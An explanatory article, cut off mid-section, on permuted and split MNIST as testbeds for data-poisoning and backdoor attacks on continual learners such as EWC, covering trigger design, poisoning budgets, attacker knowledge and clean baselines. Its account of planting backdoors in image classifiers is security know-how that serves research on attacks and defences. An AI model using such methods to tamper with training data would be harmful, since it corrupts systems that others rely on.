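# Permuted MNIST and split MNIST as tests of attacks on continual learning, and what their results can show

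## Continual learning, poisoned data, and why MNIST became the usual test

Permuted MNIST and split MNIST are two sequences of image-classification tasks built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Both are standard tests in continual learning, which means training one model on a sequence of tasks, usually without keeping the data from earlier ones. Since at least 2020, security researchers have also used them to study how tampering with one task's data can make the model fail on another task.

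Permuted MNIST and split MNIST are both built from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that dates from 1994 or shortly before. It contains 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of the digits 0 to 9, each a greyscale picture of 28×28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Staff of the US Census Bureau and American high-school students wrote the digits. The images are easy to classify. A plain linear classifier gets about 12% of the test images wrong, a small fully connected network under 2%, and a good convolutional network about 0.25%.

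Every task in permuted MNIST is to tell all ten digits apart, but each task applies its own fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image. The shuffled digits look like noise to a person. Split MNIST leaves the pixels in place and divides the digits into five tasks, each with two digits to tell apart: 0 or 1, 2 or 3, 4 or 5, 6 or 7, and 8 or 9.

### Catastrophic forgetting

A neural network stores everything it has learned in one set of numbers, its weights, which all tasks share. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016) describes how training on task B after task A changes weights that A depended on, so the network abruptly loses its ability to do A. This loss of accuracy on earlier tasks is called catastrophic forgetting. It does not occur when the images of all tasks are mixed together, because training then adjusts the weights for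 every task at once, so a lack of room in the network does not explain it.

*An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) describes an extreme case of forgetting. Some learners, such as support vector machines, have a training objective with a single best solution, which they reach from any starting point. After such a learner has trained on a second task, any success it still has on the first comes only from chance similarities between the two. In a neural network, many sets of weights do equally well, and the set that training reaches depends on where it began. Several methods for reducing forgetting use this freedom to look for a solution to the new task close to the old weights.

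### Elastic weight consolidation

The method that early attack studies tested most directly is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced. Suppose a network has finished task A, with weight number $i$ at the value $a_i$, and now trains on task B. Ordinary training would minimise the loss on B alone. EWC minimises

$$L_{\text{EWC}}(w) = L_B(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - a_i)^2$$

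Here $w$ stands for all the weights, $L_B(w)$ is the loss on task B, and the sum runs over every weight $w_i$ in the network. The squared bracket measures how far a weight has moved since the end of task A, and $F_i$ is the importance of that weight for task A. The experimenter chooses the constant $\lambda$, which sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one; at zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training. With $\lambda = 2$, moving a weight by 0.5 adds a penalty of 2.5 if its importance is 10, but only 0.025 if its importance is 0.1, so training on B will mostly change the less important weight.

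The importance $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix, evaluated at the weights that ended task A. With $N$ images from that task, an estimate of it is

$$F_i \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} s_{n,i}^2, \qquad s_{n,i} = \frac{\partial}{\partial w_i}\,\log P(y_n \mid x_n; w)\Big|_{w=a}$$

To compute $F_i$, one takes an image $x_n$ from task A and draws a label $y_n$ from the probabilities the network assigns to that image. The rate at which the label's log-probability changes with weight $i$ is $s_{n,i}$, and $F_i$ is the average of $s_{n,i}^2$ over many images. A common shortcut, the empirical Fisher, uses the training labels instead of drawing new ones.

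This quantity comes from a Bayesian argument. After both tasks, the log-probability of a set of weights is the log-likelihood of B's data plus the log-probability of the weights given A's data, up to a constant. The second term therefore contains everything the network should retain about A. Nobody can compute that term exactly, so EWC replaces it with a bell curve centred on the old values $a_i$, with $F_i$ setting how narrow the curve is along each weight. The logarithm of a bell curve is quadratic, which is why the penalty is squared. The Fisher information suits this purpose because it matches the curvature of the loss near a minimum, needs only first derivatives, and is never negative. For a third task, EWC adds another penalty of the same kind.

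Weighting the penalty by importance matters in practice. When Kirkpatrick and colleagues penalized changes to every weight equally, the network kept much more of task A but could not learn B properly. They also found that the importance estimate is imperfect. In a network that had learned a single Atari game, they disturbed the weights only in directions that were irrelevant to the output according to the Fisher information, and performance still fell. EWC therefore leaves some useful weights unprotected, and some forgetting should be expected even without an attacker. To subtract this forgetting, an attack study needs a clean baseline, which is the same learner's accuracy on each task when no data has been poisoned.

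### Synaptic intelligence and replay

Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, kept the quadratic penalty but changed the measure of importance. EWC measures importance once, at the end of a task, whereas synaptic intelligence keeps a running total throughout training. At each step it multiplies the change in a weight by the gradient of the loss, which estimates how much of the fall in the loss that weight caused. At the end of the task it divides the total by the squared distance the weight has moved, plus a small constant to prevent division by zero. Results on permuted MNIST were comparable to those of EWC, and Zenke and colleagues suggest this may simply be because the two importance measures are correlated.

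Replay instead trains the learner on old material together with the new, so that the tasks are partly mixed again. The old material may be stored images or, in generative replay, imitations from a generator, a second network trained to produce them. In *Catastrophic Learning*, Kluss and Bunzel (2026) call replay the most common family of methods. The EWC paper had dismissed it as impractical for long sequences of tasks because the store of old data would grow with each task, but some replay methods keep a fixed-size buffer and fill it with representative images.

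### Poisoned training data and backdoors

None of these methods accounts for possible tampering with the data. Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020) made that point in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, then attacked EWC on permuted and split MNIST.

Data poisoning is tampering with training data to change the trained model's behaviour. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and looks for inputs that the trained model gets wrong. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025) calls poisoning "indiscriminate" when the attacker wants the model to perform badly overall.

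A backdoor is narrower and harder to notice. The attacker takes a small share of the training images, adds the same small pattern (the trigger) to each, and gives them all the same false label. A model trained on this mixture learns the real classes from the clean images, and it also learns to associate the trigger with the false label. It behaves normally on ordinary test images, but when the attacker adds the trigger to a test image, the model tends to predict the false label, whatever the image shows. In the experiments of Umer and colleagues, the trigger was a grey 3×3 square in the lower right corner, 9 of the 784 pixels, and the attacker added it to 1% of the training data of each poisoned task.

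Continual learning gives an attacker more opportunities to poison data than training a model once, because the learner takes in a new training set with every task, perhaps from a new source each time. The attacker can also choose when to attack. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) treats the number of opportunities as a basic property of the attacker. It distinguishes attackers who can poison only a fixed number of tasks, however long the sequence, from those whose opportunities grow in proportion to its length.

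Attacks differ in when the poisoned data arrives. *BadGCL* (2026), a study of continual learning on graph data, plants a backdoor in the first task and checks after each later task whether it still works. Umer and colleagues tried to make the model fail on the first task while leaving that task's training data clean. They put the poisoned images in later tasks, in one version only in the last. This can succeed because the tasks share weights: a network that learns to link a grey square with the digit 0 while training on task 5 may make the same link when the square appears on an image from task 1. Kluss and Bunzel add attacks on future tasks. In one, the attacker labels images of the digit 2 as 9 before the learner has seen any real 9s, to make the real ones harder to learn later.

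Attacks that come after a task has been learned are hard to defend against. The operator may have tested the model on task 1, found nothing wrong and discarded the data. Even if the data were kept, checking it again would reveal nothing, since it was clean. Standard defences such as outlier detection also assume that only a small fraction of the training data is bad. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* considers this assumption a poor fit for continual learning. An attacker who supplies the data for one task may control a small part of the whole sequence but everything the learner sees during that task.

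Umer and colleagues also argue that a method against forgetting will preserve what the network learns from the attacker along with what it learns from legitimate data. At the end of a poisoned task, EWC averages the Fisher information over that task's images, including the triggered ones, so it can assign high importance to weights that connect the trigger to the false label and limit how much later training changes them. Some newer attacks are designed to produce this effect. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) describes one, the Latent Task Backdoor, that places the trigger's influence in the network's most stable neurons so that it survives later clean tasks. The argument applies only when at least one more task follows the poisoned one. If the attacker poisons only the final task, no later training could erase the trigger, so a successful attack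 is not evidence that EWC preserved anything.

### Where the two benchmarks came from

Neither sequence began as a security test. Goodfellow and colleagues built three pairs of tasks to study how the relationship between two tasks affects forgetting. The similar tasks were Amazon reviews from two product categories, and the dissimilar tasks were Amazon reviews and MNIST digits. The third pair, called "input reformatting", used MNIST with the pixels shuffled in two different ways.

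The original permuted MNIST experiment tested whether a network could reuse features from one task in another, much as a Spanish speaker learning Italian can reuse the grammar and learn new words. A network that had learned one shuffled MNIST could keep its higher-level features, such as detectors for pen strokes, and learn only which pixels now make up a stroke. The experiment covered four activation functions, with and without dropout, and 25 random settings of each. The better networks coped reasonably well with both tasks, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, helped throughout. But the results were mostly negative on the reuse of features. The first-layer weights of the best network looked much the same before and after the second task, which suggested that the upper layers had adapted to a scrambled input while the lower ones stayed much the same.

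Kirkpatrick and colleagues extended the pair to a sequence of tasks, each with its own random permutation, and tested how many a network could learn and retain. Earlier methods had worked reasonably well on up to two permutations. With EWC, the error grew only modestly over many more tasks. For the basic comparison, they used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 400 units and trained it for 20 passes through each task's data. Such a network ignores which pixels are neighbours, so every permutation is as hard as the original problem, and experimenters can create an unlimited number of equally difficult tasks.

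They also compared which weights mattered for two permuted tasks. The early layers used largely separate weights for each task, while the layers near the output used the same weights for both, which they attributed to the labels being the same in every task. A false label learned in a late task could plausibly affect an early one through these shared weights, but the measurement involved no attacker and so cannot confirm this.

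The five-part form of split MNIST comes from Zenke and colleagues. Their network had two hidden layers of 256 units and trained for 10 passes on each pair of digits. Each pair had its own output head, a separate set of output units from which the model chooses, to keep the digits of different tasks from interfering at the last layer. Without the protective penalty, accuracy on the first two pairs had dropped back to chance, 50%, by the end of the sequence. With the penalty, it declined only slightly. The same 2017 paper also reports results on permuted MNIST with ten tasks.

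The name "split MNIST" also covers other arrangements. Researchers have divided the digits into halves, 0–4 and 5–9, since at least 2013, and *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting with hard attention to the task* (2018) uses this two-task version under the name split MNIST. It reports average accuracies after both tasks ranging from 71.3% for plain training to 99.0% for its proposed method. These figures are not comparable with results on five pairs, so a published split MNIST figure is a useful reference point only if the reader knows which split it belongs to.

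### Why security researchers took them over

The only reason Umer and colleagues give for choosing these benchmarks is that they were the two most common in continual learning. This is a reason of convenience, but the benchmarks also have properties that an attack study needs.

The most obvious reason for using MNIST is that it takes little compute. Each combination of learner, attack, poisoned task and share of poisoned data needs training from scratch, preferably several times. Kluss and Bunzel report more than 4,480 simulations across MNIST and one harder dataset. Small networks trained on small images make that many runs practical. MNIST especially reduces the computation for EWC, because the exact Fisher calculation has to sum over all possible labels and MNIST has at most ten.

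A second property is that published results already exist for the learners under attack. If a new implementation of EWC forgets far more on permuted MNIST than the literature reports, the experimenter knows to look for a bug before adding any poison. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) replicated the original EWC paper under the same title, *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, and again found that EWC forgets much less than plain training on permuted MNIST but learns new tasks slightly less well.

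Another reason to use MNIST is that these learners are highly accurate on it when nobody attacks them, which makes the damage from an attack easy to see. In the experiments of Umer and colleagues, EWC without any poison finished with an average accuracy of 97.1% on the five permuted tasks and 99.1% on the five split tasks, and no single task fell below 96%. A ten-point drop on task 1 would stand out against those results. In contrast, a network that Zenke and colleagues trained without protection against forgetting was at chance on the first two digit pairs by the end of training. An attack on those pairs could hardly have lowered its accuracy further, so an experiment on that network could not have detected the attack.

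Comparing permuted and split MNIST should also help show whether an attack depends on tasks having classes in common, because the experimenter can vary this while keeping the same images, network and trigger. Every permuted MNIST task contains a 0, so the attacker can repeatedly teach the network to associate the trigger with 0. In split MNIST, no digit occurs in two tasks, so the attacker has to choose a false label from each task's pair of digits.

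The comparison is imperfect because permuted and split MNIST differ in other ways too. A permuted task has ten classes and a chance level of 10%, while a split task has two classes and a chance level of 50%. Poisoning 1% of the data means 600 images in a permuted task that uses the full training set and roughly 120 in a split task. It is also disputable which benchmark is harder. Umer and colleagues call split MNIST "considerably more challenging", yet their clean learner scored higher on it. The difficulty of split MNIST depends heavily on whether the model is given the task identity of each test image.

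### MNIST in recent poisoning research

Studies of attacks on continual learning still use MNIST, but now rarely on its own. In the clearest recent example, Kluss and Bunzel tested six attacks in 2026 against three current learners, all of which had to choose among every class seen so far. They used both MNIST and Split-CIFAR10, a sequence built from small colour photographs of animals and vehicles. Because they presented the digits as successive new classes, their MNIST results can't be compared directly with the older figures for permuted tasks or for digit pairs with separate heads.

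Other 2026 studies use different data. *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* configures its backdoor attacks for Split CIFAR-10/100 and Split Tiny-ImageNet, with 5% of each affected task poisoned, five times the share that sufficed in the 2020 experiments. Ariffin et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach*, poisoned the replay buffer of a network intrusion detection system, and *BadGCL* examines the problem on graph data. These few papers cannot establish how common MNIST still is, but they suggest that its role has changed since 2020, when the two MNIST sequences provided all the evidence for an attack on EWC. By 2026, readers can expect a study that includes MNIST to test on harder data as well.

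## Building the two task sequences and checking the learner before any attack

Both sequences take only a few lines of code to build, but some choices in that code affect how much a learner forgets and how a poisoned task can damage an earlier one. Anyone who runs or reads an attack study needs to know those choices.

### Permuted MNIST

To build permuted MNIST, the experimenter writes each 28×28 image as a list of 784 pixel values. For each task $t$, a random number generator produces one reordering $\pi_t$ of the positions 1 to 784. An image $x$ then becomes a new image $x'$ with

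$$x'_j = x_{\pi_t(j)}, \qquad j = 1, \dots, 784$$

The experimenter draws a pixel permutation $\pi_t$ once and applies it to every training and test image of task $t$. Pixel $j$ of the new image is pixel $\pi_t(j)$ of the old one, and the label stays the same. Each task therefore has all 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (Farquhar and Gal, 2018) describes the usual version, in which the first task is ordinary MNIST and the shuffling starts with the second. Umer and colleagues built their sequence this way.

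An attack study also has to set the order of shuffling and poisoning. If the attacker adds a 3×3 square before the shuffle, its nine pixels scatter to different positions in every task, and the network has to learn a new trigger each time. If the attacker adds it afterwards, the pixels stay in the same positions in every task, which makes it much more plausible that a link learned in one task will carry over to another.

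Studies differ in how many tasks they use. Umer and colleagues used five, while Hsu, Liu and colleagues used ten in *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018). *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning* (2020) and *Information-Theoretic Dual Memory System for Continual Learning* (2025) both used twenty, and both also tested on rotated MNIST, which turns the images by a random angle instead of shuffling their pixels. Longer sequences are harder. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) collects permuted MNIST results from many papers, including results for the replay method A-GEM, whose accuracy falls from about 92% after ten tasks to 89% after twenty on a network of the same size.

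### Split MNIST

To build split MNIST, the experimenter groups the images into five pairs of digits and presents the pairs one after another. MNIST has roughly 6,000 training images and 1,000 test images of each digit, so each task has about 12,000 training images and 2,000 test images. Ten digits make only five pairs, so a longer sequence requires other data.

The images can keep their ordinary labels, 0 to 9, or the experimenter can relabel each pair so that the first digit becomes class 0 and the second becomes class 1. With the second scheme, all even digits are in class 0 and all odd digits are in class 1, so the model has to learn to tell even digits from odd ones, one pair at a time.

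### The network

The usual network has two hidden layers of 400 units, as in the original EWC experiments. Umer and colleagues used it for both benchmarks. Hsu and colleagues used it for split MNIST but used 1,000 units per hidden layer for permuted MNIST. They also made ten passes through each permuted task's data, compared with four for each split task. With their batches of 128 images, that is roughly 4,700 weight updates for a permuted task and 375 for a split one. The learner therefore trains on each poisoned image more often on permuted MNIST, even when the attacker poisons the same percentage of the training data in both benchmarks.

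Network size has a large effect on forgetting. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* collects results in which EWC averages 97% accuracy after ten permuted tasks with 2,000 units per hidden layer, but 84% with 100 units. The two figures come from different research groups, so tuning may explain part of the gap. The paper concludes that permuted MNIST mainly tests whether a network has enough capacity, and recommends at least ten tasks and hidden layers of 100 or 256 units. By that standard, five tasks on a network with 400 units per layer is an easy test that an unattacked learner should pass comfortably.

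### What the model knows at test time

Besides choosing a sequence of tasks, the experimenter has to decide whether the model is told which task each test image comes from and, if not, whether it has to identify the task itself. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias distinguished the three resulting conditions in *Generative replay with feedback connections as a general strategy for continual learning* (2018) and ran both MNIST sequences under each.

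A test image of a 7 belongs to the fourth task of split MNIST, which contains the digits 6 and 7. In the task-incremental condition, the model receives the task number with the image and only has to choose between 6 and 7. In the domain-incremental condition, it does not receive the task number and only has to classify the image as the first or second digit of its pair. In the class-incremental condition, it has to choose among all ten digits, which also requires identifying the task.

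The same conditions apply to permuted MNIST. A task-incremental model is given the identity of the shuffle that produced the image and predicts the digit. A domain-incremental model predicts the digit without being given the shuffle. A class-incremental model predicts both the digit and the shuffle, so a 3 under the first shuffle and a 3 under the second count as different classes.

*Three types of incremental learning* (2022) expresses the distinction through the function that the model has to learn. With $x$ for the image, $t$ for the task and $y$ for the label within that task, the three functions are

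$$(x, t) \mapsto y, \qquad x \mapsto y, \qquad x \mapsto (t, y)$$

for task-, domain- and class-incremental learning respectively. The table below shows what this means for the output layer, with five tasks for split MNIST and ten for permuted MNIST, as in the experiments of Hsu and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Condition | Output units | Units that compete for a test image | Chance level | Same output units for every task? |
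|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split MNIST | Task-incremental | 10, in five heads of 2 | The 2 in the stated task's head | 50% | No |
| Split MNIST | Domain-incremental | 2, in one head | Both | 50% | Yes |
| Split MNIST | Class-incremental | 10, in one head | All 10 | 10% | No |
| Permuted MNIST | Task-incremental | 100, in ten heads of 10 | The 10 in the stated task's head | 10% | No |
| Permuted MNIST | Domain-incremental | 10, in one head | All 10 | 10% | Yes |
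| Permuted MNIST | Class-incremental | 100, in one head | All 100 | 1% | No |

Researchers usually run permuted MNIST as a domain-incremental test and split MNIST as either a task-incremental or a class-incremental one. A study's own label for its setting can be misleading. For example, Umer and colleagues call theirs "task incremental", but they define the term as learning distinct tasks one after another, which is true of all six rows.

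### Shared labels depend on the output head

Permuted MNIST tasks all use the same ten digits, while each split MNIST task uses different digits. How a poisoned task can affect an earlier one depends on this overlap and also on the output units.

An attacker might poison the fifth task of permuted MNIST by labelling triggered images as 0. If all tasks share one head, this trains the network to activate the same output unit that stands for 0 in task 1. The model will then classify a triggered image from task 1 as 0 if the image produces similar activity in the hidden layers. If each task has its own head, the poisoned images train the "0" unit of the fifth head and leave the "0" unit of the first head unchanged, so the same attack can affect task 1 only by changing the hidden layers.

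On split MNIST, by contrast, a shared head of two units uses one unit for the first digit of each pair, so the same unit represents 0 in task 1 and 8 in task 5. An attacker who labels triggered 9s as 8s therefore also trains the unit that represents 0 in task 1, although the two tasks have no digit in common.

Giving each task its own head separates only a small part of the network. In a network with 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 400 units, five heads of two units hold 4,010 of about 478,000 weights, or less than 1%. The tasks share all the other weights, so a later task can still damage performance on earlier ones, although separate heads remove the most direct way for this to happen.

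Comparing permuted with split MNIST therefore cannot show by itself whether an attack needs shared labels. A cleaner experiment keeps the benchmark, images and poison the same and changes only whether the tasks share an output head. For EWC, permuted MNIST is the better benchmark for this experiment, because EWC does well there with either a shared head or separate heads, while on split MNIST it does well only with separate heads.

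Experimenters also need to report how they train the output layer in the task-incremental condition. Some train only the head of the current task. Others train all the output units together and, at test time, ignore those that do not belong to the stated task. Farquhar and Gal tested both versions on split MNIST, and every method they tried succeeded in both. An attack may affect the two versions differently, because in the second a false label in task 5 also trains the network to lower the outputs for the digits of task 1.

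The other detail is whether, in class-incremental learning, the experimenter adds output units as new classes arrive or creates them all at the start. Hsu and colleagues found that this makes almost no difference on split MNIST, where EWC scores 19.8% either way. On permuted MNIST, creating all 100 units at the start raises EWC from 26.3% to 92.0%. A unit that exists from the start learns during the early tasks to stay off for images of other classes, whereas a unit added later starts training only when images of its own class arrive. A study that reports only "class-incremental permuted MNIST with EWC" could therefore have used a learner that fails or one that works well.

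### Clean baselines

Hsu and colleagues measured clean baselines for many learners in all three conditions, after the last task. The table shows the average accuracy over all tasks, in per cent, for the learners used most in attack studies. Each figure is the mean of ten runs. "Plain training" means no protection against forgetting, and "all data at once" means the network trained on every task together, which gives an upper limit.

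| Learner | Split, task-incr. | Split, domain-incr. | Split, class-incr. | Permuted, task-incr. | Permuted, domain-incr. | Permuted, class-incr. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 93.5 | 55.2 | 19.7 | 93.4 | 74.1 | 14.0 |
| EWC | 97.7 | 58.9 | 19.8 | 95.4 | 91.0 | 26.3 |
| Synaptic intelligence | 98.6 | 64.8 | 19.7 | 96.3 | 93.9 | 58.5 |
| Generative replay | 99.5 | 95.7 | 91.2 | 92.5 | 95.1 | 92.2 |
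| All data at once | 99.5 | 98.6 | 97.5 | 98.0 | 97.9 | 98.0 |

Hsu and colleagues copied their generative replay figures from the 2018 paper, which used the same network and training procedure, so these figures are not an independent check on van de Ven and Tolias. Umer and Polikar trained their own generative replay learner for their attack study, *Adversarial Targeted Forgetting in Regularization and Generative Based Continual Learning Models* (2021). Without poison, the learner averaged 95.4% on domain-incremental split MNIST and 90.4% on the class-incremental version, close to the figures in the table.

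EWC and synaptic intelligence work on split MNIST only when the model is given the task identity. The class-incremental average of 19.8% is above the 10% chance level, but it is what one would expect from a model that gets about 99% on the last of five tasks and 0% on the other four. Farquhar and Gal ran EWC on the same test and found that the model classified the most recent pair of digits correctly but had completely forgotten the rest. The domain-incremental average of 58.9% has a similar explanation. If EWC scores about 99% on the last pair, it must average about 49% on the other four, which is roughly chance for a choice between two classes.

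On permuted MNIST, in contrast, EWC reaches 91.0% without knowing the task. One reason may be that the last step, classifying the digits once the shuffle is undone, is the same in every task. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* examined a related learner that also protects important weights, and found that it used only 11 of the 100 units in its second hidden layer and kept their output weights fixed across tasks. Its earlier weights in effect undid each shuffle. Split MNIST with a shared head has no such constant step, because the features that separate a 0 from a 1 are of little use for separating an 8 from a 9.

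These differences also help readers infer which condition a study used when it does not describe its output layer. The clean EWC learner of Umer and colleagues averaged 99.1% on split MNIST. In the table, EWC comes near that figure only in the task-incremental condition, so their model was almost certainly given the task identity of each test image. Their clean average of 97.1% on five permuted MNIST tasks does not show whether the model was given task identity there too, because EWC does well on that benchmark with either separate heads or a shared one.

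The three conditions rank in the same order when the tasks change gradually. *Three types of incremental learning* reports a version of split MNIST in which one pair of digits gradually gives way to the next and the first pair returns at the end. A modified form of synaptic intelligence scored 98.6%, 78.4% and 42.7% in the three conditions, and a learner that replayed up to 1,000 stored images scored 99.5%, 95.7% and 93.9%.

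### Why the baseline has to be high

An attack can only destroy knowledge that the learner would otherwise still have. For a backdoor attack on one target task, the largest possible drop in accuracy is

$$D_{\max} = A_{\text{clean}} - A_{\text{floor}}$$

Here $A_{\text{clean}}$ is the clean baseline on the target task, and $A_{\text{floor}}$ is the accuracy floor, the accuracy that remains when every triggered image receives the attacker's label. If the attacker adds the trigger to every test image except those in the false class, the images in that class can still be classified correctly. The floor is therefore about 10% for a task with ten equally common classes and 50% for a task with two.

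For EWC on domain-incremental permuted MNIST, a baseline of about 91% leaves room for a drop of 81 points. On domain-incremental split MNIST, the estimated baseline on the first pair is 49%, slightly below the 50% floor, so no drop to the floor can be measured. In the class-incremental condition, the baseline on the first pair is about 0%, so an attack cannot lower it further. On a two-class task, an attacker might still push accuracy below 50% by teaching the model to swap the two answers. That would be a real effect of the poison but not forgetting, because the learner had already lost the task.

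Ignoring this limit can lead to two opposite mistakes. Someone who compares the poisoned and clean learners at the end of training will see no difference and may conclude that the learner resists the attack. Someone who compares accuracy just after task 1 with accuracy at the end of a poisoned sequence will see it fall from about 99% to 49% and may blame the attacker for forgetting that would have happened anyway.

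Umer and Polikar chose to attack learners that work without an attack. They tested EWC, online EWC and synaptic intelligence on domain-incremental rotated MNIST, where all three averaged between 93% and 95% accuracy without poison. On split MNIST with shared binary labels, they attacked only generative replay because the other methods fail there even without an attack. They also used only generative replay in their class-incremental tests. Attack results for EWC on split MNIST therefore tend to come from models with a separate head for each task, a set-up that Farquhar and Gal consider too easy to be informative about continual learning.

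The rule applies to the target task, where the baseline can be weak even when the average is high. In Umer and Polikar's class-incremental test on rotated MNIST, clean generative replay averaged 86.7% over five tasks but reached only 72.9% on the first, which was the target. The oldest task is a natural target because it shows whether an attack can affect something learned much earlier, but the learner has also had the most time to forget it.

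A baseline should also vary little from run to run. In experiments by Hsu and colleagues, online EWC averaged 42.6% accuracy on class-incremental permuted MNIST, with a standard deviation of 6.5 points over ten runs. With that much variation, a single poisoned run scoring five points lower would be very weak evidence that the attack had an effect. The experimenter should repeat the clean and poisoned training with the same set of random seeds and report the spread of both.

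Experimenters need a baseline from their own code because published baselines for the same method can differ widely. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* quotes an earlier result of 63.1% for EWC on split MNIST with separate heads, almost 35 points below what Hsu and colleagues obtained in the same condition. Much of the difference may come from tuning. Hsu and colleagues searched over values of $\lambda$, which sets the strength of the EWC penalty, and found a wide gap between the best and worst results. In one test with 78 two-class tasks, the online version of EWC finished at 82.1% with the best settings and 61.1% with the worst, compared with 58.1% for plain training. Since $\lambda$ also limits how far a poisoned task can move the weights, the experimenter should choose it on clean data and leave it unchanged for the attack.

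A high baseline accuracy does not prove that the protective method produced it. On task-incremental split MNIST, Hsu and colleagues got 98.0% accuracy from an unprotected network by switching to a simpler optimiser, stochastic gradient descent, while EWC got 97.7%. On domain-incremental permuted MNIST, an unprotected network trained with Adagrad reached 92.0%, against 91.0% for EWC. Any study of whether EWC helps to preserve an attacker's false label should therefore also train an unprotected network on the same poisoned sequence. If the false label survives equally well in that network, the experiment provides no evidence that EWC helped to preserve it.

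## Specifying the attacker and choosing the false labels

Once a learner does well on clean data, the experimenter can specify which task the attacker wants to damage, which tasks' data the attacker can alter and what share of it, what the attacker knows, and which false labels the poisoned images carry. The false labels need the most care, because a label that acts directly on an earlier task in one test condition may not be a possible answer for that task in another.

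### The target task

The target task is the one on which the attacker wants the model to fail. Umer and Polikar (2021) left its training data untouched, arguing that tampering there could be too easy to detect. In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) also argue that poisoning the target's own data would be an ordinary backdoor attack, with training and test images from the same distribution, so its success would reveal little about continual learning.

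Both studies target task 1 and say that this loses no generality, which is doubtful for the MNIST sequences. In permuted MNIST, task 1 is usually the only task with unshuffled images. In split MNIST, task 1 is to tell 0 from 1, two digits with very different shapes. A trigger that fails to make the model confuse them might still make it confuse 8 and 9.

An experimenter can test other targets without extra training. In the attack of Umer and colleagues, the poisoned images come from the current task, so they don't depend on the target. After poisoning task 5, the experimenter can add the trigger to test images from tasks 1, 2, 3 and 4 in turn and see whether the damage depends on how long ago the model learned the task. Umer and colleagues added the trigger only to test images from task 1.

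### Which tasks the attacker poisons

Umer and colleagues compared three timings, which they call sustained, short-term and acute. Each poisoned task received triggered images equal to 1% of its training data. The table gives the resulting totals for a sequence of five tasks.

| Attack | Poisoned tasks | Triggered images, permuted MNIST | Triggered images, split MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained | 2, 3, 4 and 5 | 2,400 | about 480 |
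| Short-term | 4 and 5 | 1,200 | about 240 |
| Acute | 5 | 600 | about 120 |

The sustained attack uses four times as many poisoned images as the acute one, so comparing them mixes the effects of timing and quantity. An experimenter could separate these effects by poisoning 4% of task 5 in the acute attack, which gives the same total as poisoning 1% of each of four tasks.

All three timings include the last task. Umer and Polikar poisoned every task after the first in their 2021 study and only the last task in their 2022 study. None of these experiments ends with a clean task, so they cannot show that a learner retains the false association through later clean training. A suitable test would poison only task 2, train on three clean tasks, and compare EWC with an unprotected network after task 5.

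### How much data the attacker alters

A 1% budget is 600 images in a permuted MNIST task but about 120 in a split MNIST task, which has a fifth as much training data. Readers cannot see this difference when a study reports only the percentage.

The attacker adds these images to the clean data without replacing any of it. If the attacker copies a 3, adds the grey square and labels the copy 2, the original 3 stays in the training set with its correct label. The network then trains on two versions of the same image that differ only in the square and the label, so it should easily learn to associate the square with the false label.

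The percentage of poisoned images determines how many triggered images each weight update uses, while their count determines how varied they are and how often each one recurs. With 1% poison and 128 images in a batch, each update uses about 1.3 triggered images on average on either benchmark. Umer and colleagues used the EWC implementation from *Three scenarios for continual learning* (van de Ven and Tolias, 2019), which trains for 5,000 batches on a permuted task and 2,000 on a split one. The network therefore trains on triggered images about 6,300 times during a permuted task and 2,500 times during a split task. Each individual image recurs about 11 times in the permuted task and 21 times in the split one, the reverse of the pattern under the schedule of Hsu and colleagues. The learning rate is also ten times higher for split MNIST. An attack study should therefore report the number of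 updates and the learning rate along with the percentage.

Testing several poisoning budgets is more informative than testing one. *PACOL* (Liu and Ditzler, 2023) added poisoned images to the last two of five tasks at 1%, 3% and 5%. On split MNIST, 5% of a task is about 600 images, the same number as 1% of a permuted MNIST task. Running split MNIST at both 1% and 5% would therefore allow comparisons with permuted MNIST at 1%, by equal percentage and by equal count.

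### What the attacker knows

In Umer and colleagues' attack, the attacker can add training images and alter test images but has no access to the network's weights. The attacker makes each poisoned image by adding a square and changing the label, without computing anything from the model, so the same images could be used against any learner. The attacker still needs some information about the system. To choose a label that will affect task 1, it helps to know whether the tasks share an output head and, if so, which digits share a unit.

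Liu and Ditzler studied attacks that calculate how to alter images, for which knowledge of the model matters more. Their "white-box" attacker knows the weights and has the data of both the target task and the later tasks, but doesn't know the importance values EWC assigns to the weights. A "gray-box" attacker knows the network's architecture but not its weights, and a "black-box" attacker knows neither. Attackers without the weights train a substitute network on images sampled from the target task. In the tests on EWC, the black-box substitute had 100 units per hidden layer, while the attacked network had 400.

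A specification should list the attacker's access to the model separately from its access to each task's data, because names such as "black-box" don't cover everything an attacker needs. In the 2022 study by Umer and Polikar, "black-box" means only that the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters. Liu and Ditzler's black-box attacker knows less about the network than their other attackers but has images from the target task, which the attacker of Umer and colleagues never uses. Umer and Polikar also give the attacker target-task images when the learner replays old data. *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* limits the attacker to the data of a single task.

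### The two labelling rules

On permuted MNIST, Umer and colleagues used the false label 0 in every poisoned task. They drew images at random from the digits 1 to 9 and left out real 0s, for which the label would have been correct.

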